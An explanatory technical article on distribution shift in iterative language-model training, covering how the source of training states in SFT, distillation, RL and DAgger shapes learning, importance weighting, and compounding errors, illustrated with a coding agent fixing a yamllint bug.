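# Distribution shift in iterative training loops: why the choice of states to train on determines what a model learns

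## The training loop and its states

Developers train language models in rounds. In each round, a person or a model writes text, a person or a program judges or corrects it, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, which slightly changes its behaviour. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that occur during training and those that occur once people use the model. It can affect any machine-learning system, because training can't cover every situation. When training happens in rounds, the model's own behaviour also helps determine which situations come up, so every update changes them.

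A coding agent is a language model that can search a code repository, open and edit files, and run tests. In one example, a user asks the agent to fix yamllint, a program that checks configuration files for mistakes, because it still checks files on the user's ignore list. The bug is in `config.py`, but on its third step the agent opens `linter.py`. Its developers trained it on recordings of an expert fixing bugs. The expert always went to the right file, so no recording shows how to continue after opening the wrong one. The agent may still recover, since models do generalise, but its training didn't teach it to do so.

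### Policies, states and rollouts

The agent is a *policy*: a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in a given state. At the finest grain an action is one token, the word or word fragment that a language model emits at a time. The *state* is everything the model conditions on when it makes that choice. For a model that writes a single answer, Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, defines it as the prompt plus the text so far,

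$$s_t = (x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. An agent also reads what its tools return. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, therefore write the state at turn $t$ as $(x, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$: the task, all earlier actions and all earlier observations.

Opening `linter.py` puts the agent in a new state even though it changes nothing on disk, because the agent's next action depends on a transcript that now contains the wrong file and the agent's reasons for opening it. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) make the point that a coding agent can drift away from its expert through its own earlier words as well as through its edits to the code.

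A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy from a prompt to its end, here the moment when the agent submits a patch or uses up its allowance of turns. The *prompt distribution*, $\rho$, is how often each kind of starting prompt occurs. Run a policy $\pi$ many times on prompts from $\rho$, count how often each state turns up, and the result is the policy's *state distribution*. For rollouts of $T$ steps, Nie's informal definition comes to

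$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{\Pr(s_1=s)+\Pr(s_2=s)+\dots+\Pr(s_T=s)}{T}$$

Each term in the numerator is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at that step, given a random prompt and the policy's random choices, so the fraction is the average share of a rollout that the policy spends in $s$. A real model has far too many possible transcripts to tabulate this, so researchers estimate it from samples.

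An early mistake can affect many of the states an agent meets. Suppose every rollout lasts 20 steps and the agent opens the wrong file on step 3 in one run out of five. States 4 to 20 of those runs have the mistake in their history, so it is present in 1/5 × 17/20 = 17% of the states the agent meets, compared with none in the expert's recordings.

### The loop in three steps

Nie writes round $k$ of training as three operations:

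$$s \sim q_k(s), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{S}(s), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s), z\big)$$

Each iteration of the training loop draws states from a training distribution $q_k$ and obtains a signal $z$ on them from a provider $\mathcal{S}$. The signal could be the correct next token, a longer continuation, a score, or a preference between two outputs. The loop then moves the parameters $\theta$ by a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$, which measures how badly the policy's probabilities at a state $s$ fit the signal.

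The updated policy has its own state distribution. Suppose a round teaches the agent to search for the word "ignore" before it opens anything. The agent then reaches wrong-file states less often, but it more often faces forty lines of search results, a state that perhaps no earlier round contained. The developer decides whether $q_{k+1}$ follows this change. The same parameters also determine the model's behavior in states outside $q_k$, so a round of training on bug fixing can change how the model answers a history question. Researchers call it *forgetting* when training on one task makes a model lose an ability in another.

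### Who writes the states, and who supplies the signal

The name of a training method usually indicates where both the states and the signal come from. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs, so the dataset supplies both. In *distillation*, a *student* learns from a signal supplied by a *teacher*, usually a stronger model. The teacher also writes the text in ordinary distillation, while in *on-policy distillation* the student writes it and the teacher supplies a target at each step. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) makes a model's own sampled outputs more or less likely according to a reward, which may come from a test suite, a person, or a *reward model* trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. In DAgger, an older imitation method, an expert names the right action in states that the learner reached.

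| Method | Source of the states | Source of the signal | What the agent gets with `linter.py` open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A dataset | The dataset's own next tokens | Nothing, unless a recording passes through that state |
| Ordinary distillation | The teacher's rollouts | The teacher's tokens or probabilities | Nothing, unless the teacher made the same mistake |
| On-policy distillation | The student's rollouts | The teacher's probabilities or continuations | The teacher's view of the next step |
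| RL | The current policy's rollouts | A reward | In the common case, whether the final patch passed |
| DAgger | The learner's rollouts, often mixed with the expert's | The expert's action | The expert's next step, as an example to copy |

Nie argues that the source of the states can matter as much as the form of the signal, though Nie tested this on a single model of 0.6 billion parameters. Signals do differ in how much information they provide. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the positions come from the player's own games but the only feedback is the result. It compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play superb moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches. In RL, if the coding agent fails a test at the end of a forty-step rollout, the result doesn't show that the mistake was at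 step three.

Li and colleagues split the signal further into two choices that a developer makes separately, who proposes the action $a$ and what weight $w$ it gets. In their common formula, training raises $w(s,a)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. In SFT and DAgger, the teacher proposes every action, and every action has weight one. In RL, and in the version of on-policy distillation that scores only sampled actions, the student proposes the action and the reward or the teacher determines the weight, which can be negative. If the agent, with `linter.py` open, never samples "go back and search", training cannot give that action a weight. It can make further reading of `linter.py` less likely without pointing to anything better. An expert's label adds the missing action to the data. This is a matter of *coverage*, which is how well the data include the outputs that a good policy would produce. Student-written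 data can have poor coverage even when their states are the right ones.

Real pipelines mix these methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on an on-device agent model, describes SFT on human and synthetic examples, then on-policy distillation, in which a teacher provides a target for each token of the student's rollouts, and then RL against reward models, automatic checkers and task success. The source of the signal changes at both transitions, but the source of the states changes only at the first, when the student starts to generate its own.

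### On-policy data and covariate shift

*On-policy data* are data whose states and outputs both come from the model being trained. All other data are *off-policy*, including text from a person, another model, an older version of the model, or the same model under a different prompt. DAgger's data are a hybrid under this definition, combining the learner's states with the expert's actions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies the term to the states alone, so a method can be called "on-policy" even when a teacher supplies every target.

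*Off-policy* also differs from *offline*, which means learning from a fixed dataset. A rollout collected on Monday is on-policy that day, but after a week of updates it shows how an older version of the agent behaved. Rescoring it with the teacher updates the training signal but not the states. Replaying the expert's first three steps and letting the agent choose the fourth doesn't produce the agent's own states either, because the agent makes that choice from the expert's history, which does not contain `linter.py`.

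The agent's problem on step four is what statisticians call *covariate shift*. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues define it in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ between training and test while the conditional distribution of outputs $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Here $x$ is the state and $y$ is the right action. When the agent has the wrong file open, it should find where the program reads its settings, both before and after release. Only the frequency of that situation has changed, from never to fairly often. In spam filtering, one of the applications that Sugiyama and colleagues list, senders can change the mix of emails regardless of what the filter does. A policy, however, causes its own shift, because its actions can lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and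 Imitation Learning* (2025) explains.

### KL divergence in both directions

Pulling a student towards a teacher requires some measure of how far apart their probabilities are in a given state. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

which averages the log-ratio of the two distributions over actions drawn from the first. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ therefore changes the answer. In distillation, *forward* KL puts the teacher first and *reverse* KL puts the student first.

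Suppose that with `linter.py` open the teacher would search for "ignore" with probability 0.50, open `config.py` with probability 0.49, and keep reading with probability 0.01. Here are two imperfect students, with the divergences in natural-log units:

| | Search | Open `config.py` | Keep reading | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student that commits | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
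| Student that hedges | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The hedging student scores much better under forward KL, even though it still reads the wrong file 30% of the time, because it gives decent probability to everything the teacher is likely to do. The student that commits scores better under reverse KL, because the teacher would also do nearly everything that student does. Song and Zheng illustrate the same difference with a two-peaked teacher distribution and a student that can form only one peak. Under forward KL, the student spreads over both peaks and the gap between them, while under reverse KL it settles near one peak.

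SFT on a teacher's text amounts to minimising forward KL, up to a constant, and Thinking Machines' version of on-policy distillation minimises reverse KL. At any single state, however, the direction of the KL is independent of which model wrote the state, so the direction alone doesn't make a method on-policy. Nie's formula for on-policy distillation, for example, applies forward KL to states that the student wrote. The two choices are linked only when the divergence is computed over whole outputs. That divergence is a sum of per-step divergences, averaged over prefixes from whichever model comes first in the formula, so forward KL over whole outputs uses the teacher's prefixes and reverse KL uses the student's.

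### Prompts, prefixes and judges

Three things can differ between the yamllint agent's training and its use: the prompts, the prefixes that the agent itself has written, and how competent the judge is on new outputs. People tend to call all three "distribution shift", which is unfortunate because they have different remedies.

A prompt mismatch exists before the agent acts. For example, the training tasks may be clear, complete bug reports while users send two vague lines. Lauffer and colleagues found a large effect of this sort while collecting data with a student model that started each task and an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that finished it. The pair succeeded 62.3% of the time on 2,308 tasks from a set chosen to be feasible for language models. With the same procedure, the same pair succeeded 12% of the time on 2,476 further tasks from the same benchmark.

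The wrong-file case is a prefix mismatch. Lauffer and colleagues include a real rollout on this yamllint bug that is messier than the invented one. The student opened `config.py` early, missed the fault, and then kept cycling through `linter.py`, `cli.py` and `config.py`, fifty lines at a time, until it had used 29 turns. The expert took over partway through the file, read to the end, and found that the code accepted only a text string where the user had supplied a list. The student had already trained on 2,000 recordings of this same expert.

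To measure how far such histories diverge, the same team ran two imitation-trained students and the expert 50 times each on ten tasks, converted every history into a vector with an embedding model, and compared the students' vectors with the expert's turn by turn. The distance between student and expert fell slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and kept rising after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low. Because the experiment covered only ten tasks and embeddings also register harmless differences in phrasing, the results are evidence that the histories diverge, but little evidence of how much this harms the students' performance.

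How often a run ends with an edit to the wrong file depends a lot on the model. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the failures of a 4-billion-parameter agent after SFT, and it classified 23.8% of the unsuccessful patches as edits to the wrong file. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 and somewhat different categories for their 32-billion-parameter student, and the figure was 2.7%. That student more often got stuck in loops, which accounted for 58% of the runs in which it submitted nothing.

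The judge is also reliable only on some outputs. A reward model trained on last month's outputs must score this month's, so the judge itself now faces covariate shift. Unit tests miss other kinds of problems. Lauffer and colleagues found student-influenced rollouts that read the same files repeatedly and still passed every test. Their larger model solved 36.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, when these rollouts were left in the training data, and 40.0% when they were filtered out.

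A teacher's reliability depends on the text it is given. Song and Zheng report that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher's continuations become less accurate as the student-written prefix gets longer. Thinking Machines give an example in which a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher answers the question correctly when it starts from scratch. When scoring the student's response, it gave low probability to the phrases that led to the mistake, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

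Letting the agent write its own training states addresses the prefix mismatch but leaves the prompts unchanged. It can also make the teacher a less reliable judge, because the teacher has to continue transcripts it would never have produced. For example, a teacher that would have gone straight to `config.py` may just keep reading `linter.py` if that file is already open.

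## How the weighting of training states changes the learned model

Even if a teacher labelled every state perfectly, a developer would still have to choose how often each state appears in training. Whether that choice changes the final model depends on whether the model can get all the states right at once.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked this out for statistical models. A model is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. Given enough data, such a model reaches the same answer under any weighting that covers the inputs, and Shimodaira showed that for large samples the plain, unweighted fit is the best choice. A model is *misspecified* if no setting reproduces the truth. It has to make errors somewhere, and the weighting decides where.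 For large samples the best correction is then *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where the two $p$'s are the frequencies of input $x$ in use and in training. If wrong-file states make up 17% of what the yamllint agent meets but only 1% of its training data, each of them gets a weight of 17, and every other state gets 0.83/0.99, or about 0.84.

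### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ and the model is a straight line through the origin, $y = wx$. There are two inputs, an ordinary one at $x = 1$ and a strange one at $x = 3$, with weights $p_1$ and $p_3$. Least squares picks the $w$ that minimises $p_1(w-1)^2 + p_3(3w-9)^2$, which is

$$w = \frac{p_1 + 27p_3}{p_1 + 9p_3}$$

| Weight at $x=1$ | Weight at $x=3$ | Fitted $w$ | Error at $x=1$ | Error at $x=3$ |
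|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.98 | 1.98 | 0.07 |

The labels are exact in both rows. Moving the weight to the strange input nearly eliminates the error on that input but nearly doubles the error on the ordinary one.

Adding a squared term, so that the model is $y = wx + vx^2$, removes the conflict. Only $w = 0$ and $v = 1$ fit both inputs exactly, so every pair of positive weights leads to the same model.

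The weights still affect how long training takes, so they can change the learned model if training stops early. For example, gradient descent can start from $w = v = 0$ and minimize half the weighted squared error with a step size of 0.1. If the strange input has weight 0.1, then after 100 steps the model predicts 8.99 at $x = 3$, where the truth is 9. If it has weight 0.001, the model predicts about 6.6 after 100 steps and needs roughly 3,200 steps to get as close.

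Noisy labels add another cost, because a model needs more examples to pin down whatever its training inputs rarely reveal. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that for a broad class of well-specified models, no method beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. Its extra error in use is still proportional to

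$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $I_S$ measures how much the training inputs reveal about each parameter, and $I_T$ measures how much a mistake in each parameter costs in use. So the choice of inputs can determine how much data a developer needs even when reweighting them is pointless. Ge and colleagues also argue that modern networks are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified. If that's right, importance weights should do little for them.

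### Networks that fit all their training data

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on image and text classifiers. In their main experiment, they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. The result held when they flipped 5% of the labels at random, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

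The usual explanation is that classifiers generally minimise cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero, so a network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. The examples closest to the decision boundary come to account for most of the remaining loss, and a linear classifier's boundary drifts towards the one with the widest margin on either side. Doubling an example's weight is like including it twice, which doesn't move the widest-margin boundary.

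Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, the weights change how fast this drift happens but not where it ends. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. When no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights do change the final classifier, much as they change the straight line fitted to a curve.

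Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) gave the main reply to Byrd and Lipton in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* They argue that the weights fail to influence the final boundary because of the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls off exponentially with an example's distance from the boundary, so they replaced it with a loss that falls off polynomially. The weights then influenced the final boundary even when the model classified every training example correctly, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

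This remedy doesn't extend to every kind of loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, 2022) proved that, for regression with squared error, a linear model with more parameters than examples reaches the same solution under any weighting that drives its training error to zero. Very wide neural networks reach nearly the same solution under any such weighting. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its own training data, which brings back the trade-off.

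These results describe what happens in the limit of long training, and developers usually stop well before that. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Fine-tuning of ordinary length therefore ends while the weights still affect the model. The experiments are also indirect evidence about states, because they varied the weights of whole classes rather than how often an agent meets certain transcripts.

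### Language models with limited capacity

Large language models see much of their pretraining text only once and don't come close to fitting all of it, so they are more like the straight line than the cat-and-dog network.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the mixture, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Even with longer training, accuracy at a 20% share was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

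Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity minimises its total loss by using each unit of capacity where it reduces loss the most, so it favours web text over rare biographies until the biographies become common enough. The threshold was lower for larger models. Invented biographies are an extreme case, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with anyone else's, whereas an agent that can recover from one wrong file has probably learnt something about recovering from others. But the same team found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, which has a general rule, so the effect isn't confined to memorised facts.

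A newer experiment separates how often a model sees some data from how much each example counts. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for every token of mathematics. In one run they doubled the weight of the mathematics loss after a warm-up period and left the data unchanged. The score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27.

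Each figure comes from a single run, but an eleven-point gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights don't matter in large networks. Both scores went up, so the change doesn't look like a pure trade-off. Weights also act as separate learning rates for the two kinds of data, and the original rate for mathematics was apparently too low for a run of that length, much like the weight of 0.001 in the regression. At larger weights, further gains in mathematics eventually came with losses in knowledge.

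### States that never occur in training

The discussion so far applies only if each state occurs at least occasionally in training. The *support* of a distribution is the set of states with probability above zero, and weighting can't add states to it. If $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero, the importance weight is undefined because its denominator is zero, and there is no example of $x$ to weight.

If the strange input has no weight, however, training the model with the squared term only requires that $w + v = 1$. Starting from $w = v = 0$, gradient descent converges to $w = v = 0.5$, where the model predicts 6 at $x = 3$, and further training doesn't change this. Starting from $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, the model already fits the ordinary input, so training leaves $w$ and $v$ unchanged and the model predicts 3. The model's answer at $x = 3$ therefore depends on where training began, even though the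 training data are perfect and the model can represent the truth.

Earlier training often gives a language model a good starting point. An agent trained on flawless recordings may know how to back out of `linter.py` because its pretraining data covered debugging. But giving those recordings more weight doesn't make this any more likely, and a developer would do better to collect some examples that contain the wrong file. Byrd and Lipton saw a milder version of the problem when they removed part of one class from the training set. The network then assigned more test images to the other class, and increasing the weight of the remaining examples didn't correct this.

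### When the update changes the states

In the regression, the inputs stay put while the model changes. A policy's states don't, and Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact formula for what follows. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, and let the *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)$ be how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and follow $\pi$ afterwards, than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Their *performance difference lemma* states that for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

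$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\; a\sim \pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less, and $d^{\pi'}$ discounts later states in the same way. For undiscounted rollouts of $T$ steps, $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. The advantages are those of the old policy, but they are averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits, so rollouts collected from the old policy have the wrong distribution of states for this calculation.

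Suppose an update has these effects on the yamllint agent:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Opens `linter.py` first | 5% | 25% |
| Succeeds after opening `config.py` first | 60% | 70% |
| Succeeds after opening `linter.py` first | 40% | 10% |
| Succeeds overall | 59% | 55% |

Opening the wrong file more often loses 0.20 × (60 − 40) = 4 percentage points. Averaged over the old policy's states, the change in later behaviour adds 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 points, so the update appears to gain 4 points overall. Averaged over the new policy's states, the same change adds 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0 points, so the update loses 4 points. The totals differ because the update helps in the states that made up most of the old data but does harm in a state that was rare until the update made it common.

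Reinforcement learning for language models normally relies on the calculation that gave the wrong answer here. As Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the usual objective takes its states from the policy that generated the rollouts and matches the true gain only to first order, for small changes in the policy. Kakade and Langford's solution was to follow the proposed policy with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. The expected gain shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, while the error from the shift in states shrinks roughly with $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step improves the policy if the proposed policy has a positive average advantage on the old states.

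It is less clear how small the step must be for long outputs, where changing an early token alters every later state. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the classical worst-case error for a 4,096-token answer when the two policies differ by a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The result was 1,677, although the highest possible reward was 1. Their own bounds reduce this to about 4 in a favourable example, which still guarantees nothing unless the measured divergence is concentrated in a few places. Bounds this loose leave the success of such training largely unexplained in theory, though they don't show that it fails.

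### The mismatch coefficient

Small steps can keep each update from doing harm and still leave the policy far from the best one. Suppose training has reached a point where no change of policy would gain more than $\varepsilon$ in average advantage on the current policy's states. Kakade and Langford showed that the distance from an optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\; \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}$$

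The last factor is the largest ratio, across all states, between how often the two policies visit a state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls a ratio of this kind the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, with the training distribution in the denominator. If an optimal policy spends 20% of its steps in a state where the current policy spends 0.1%, the coefficient is at least 200. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the coefficient is infinite if the current policy never visits that state, which makes the bound useless.

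Training on the states a model actually visits can make learning very slow. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which the policy at first spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. Learning in the common state makes the policy stay there more, and the rare state's share falls as low as one in ten million. The policy needs experience of the rare state to improve, so performance stays flat for a very long time, even though all of the data are on-policy. Importance weighting doesn't solve such problems, because the weights on the few useful rollouts can become exponentially large.

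Kakade and Langford recommend starting some rollouts from a broader set of states, ideally states that a good policy tends to visit. For a coding agent that keeps opening the wrong file, this could mean starting some runs with `config.py` already open and the expert's first steps in the transcript, so the agent can practise a repair it would rarely reach by itself.

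## How errors compound when a model acts on its own outputs

A model that copies an expert almost perfectly can still do much worse than the expert, because one mistake may lead to a state that the expert's recordings don't cover, where further mistakes are likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this effect for *behaviour cloning*, the robotics term for SFT on an expert's recordings. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability $e$ in the states that the expert visits, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $T^2e$, compared with about $Te$ if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

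### Where the square comes from

Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. Suppose the expert $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same state. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $e$ be the average of the $e_t$.

Now run both from the same prompt, with the same luck in the environment. Until the learner's first mistake, the two pass through the same states and pay the same costs, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that, at worst, the learner pays 1 on each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left while the expert pays nothing. Therefore

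$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the model can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin. The derivation assumes that every step after the first mistake goes as badly as possible, because $e$ measures the error rate only on the expert's states.

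Take a learner that errs once in a thousand steps, on runs of 100 steps, and never recovers from a mistake. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, so the expected cost is a sum that Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use to explain the bound:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T - \frac{(1-e)\big(1-(1-e)^T\big)}{e} \;\approx\; 4.9$$

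If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, an average run would lose $Te = 0.1$ steps, about a fiftieth as many. About nine runs in ten contain no mistake, and the others lose 51 steps on average.

The square isn't just the product of a loose proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. The model errs with probability $e$ when it reads the correct previous item. When it reads its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes is

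$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This count arises, for example, in a string of yes-or-no answers where each depends on the one before. A mistake reverses every later answer until a second mistake undoes the reversal. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives 4.7.

### Recoverability

Most tasks are more forgiving. Suppose that a lost learner has a fixed chance, at each step, of getting back to a familiar state, where it again errs with probability 0.001. The expected costs are then:

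| Chance of recovery at each step | Cost over 100 steps | Cost over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 368 |
| 1% | 3.6 | 83 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Certain | 0.10 | 1.0 |

With a 10% chance of recovery, a run ten times as long accumulates about eleven times as much error, which is close to linear growth. Without recovery, it accumulates 75 times as much.

Ross and colleagues have a theorem for this. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and let $e'$ be the learner's error rate in the states that *the learner* visits. Then

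$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,e'$$

If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. But if some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a database, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the error bound quadratic in $T$ again.

An expert who found `linter.py` open would go back and search, so for the yamllint agent $u$ is perhaps two or three steps. The agent itself may not go back. The recovery chances in the table are the learner's own, and $e'$ includes the states after a mistake, which the recordings leave out. So even on a task where the expert can easily recover from mistakes, the error of a learner trained only on the expert's successes can grow quadratically with the number of steps. DAgger has a linear bound on such tasks because it trains the learner on labels for the states the learner itself reaches.

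### Exposure bias in generated text

Researchers call the prefix mismatch in text generation *exposure bias*, and next-token training on somebody else's text *teacher forcing*. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss, so the same theory puts the accumulated error of a $T$-token text between $Te$ and $T^2e$. Here $e$ is the average KL divergence per token between a reference model and the model being tested.

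In one experiment, a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was given 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and continued each one up to 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same articles served as the reference. Accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length. Compounding raised accumulated error by 61% when the model always chose its most probable token, and by 39% when it sampled from its probabilities.

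For a text of 500 tokens, the theoretical upper limit is 500 times the lower one, and the measured totals were only about 1.4 to 1.6 times the lower one. The quadratic term seems to be real, but its coefficient is tiny at this length. The reference model's scores for the later tokens are also questionable, because it was trained on clean articles and has to score GPT-2's mistakes.

When the model always chose the most probable token, about 90% of four-token sequences were repetitions, compared with 19% when it sampled tokens using the same parameters. Once in a loop, the model stays there as long as it keeps choosing the most probable token, but a little randomness can get it out.

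*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes a more direct test of recovery, in which language models continued 100-token prefixes of real, model-written, shuffled or random text. The models returned to text of reasonable quality even after scrambled prefixes, whereas compounding errors should have led to badly distorted text. The paper presents this as evidence against error accumulation.

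The comparison was qualitative, and a scrambled prefix is unusually easy to recover from because the model can ignore it and write something sensible. A wrong sign in the middle of a fluent derivation is harder to notice, and the remaining lines depend on it. Consistent with this, Song and Zheng report that a teacher's continuations get less accurate after longer student-written prefixes. Exposure bias probably matters less for casual prose than for long calculations.

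Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's predictions, can't show whether errors compound when the model acts on its own outputs, because it averages the error per token over text that the model didn't write. Robotics has the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low loss on held-out recordings doesn't guarantee success at the task, and recommends checking the loss against full runs.

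### When longer runs cost nothing extra

The quadratic bound describes what a policy with a given error rate $e$ could do, but training may not produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that behaviour cloning matches the expert exactly after one recording in the environment that Ross and Bagnell built to demonstrate quadratic growth.

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra went much further and proved that a cloned policy's shortfall need not depend on the length of the run at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for language models. It holds under these conditions:

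- The *policy class* $\Pi$, meaning all the policies that the model can represent, contains the expert's policy.
- Training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ with the lowest *log loss*, which is the sum of $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over all recorded actions.
- The data are $n$ independent, complete runs of the expert, on prompts from the same distribution as in use.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, however long the run is.

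Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm H} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is again expected reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Similar results cover infinite classes. $D_{\mathrm H}$ is the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how much the two policies' probability distributions over complete runs differ. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner's success rate is within 5.8 percentage points of the expert's, whether a run takes 40 steps or 4,000.

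The reward condition removes one of the two factors of $T$, the one that counts ruined steps. If a run can only pass or fail, a mistake can make at most one run fail. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the learner makes at least one mistake in 9.5% of runs, so its success rate falls by at most 9.5 percentage points.

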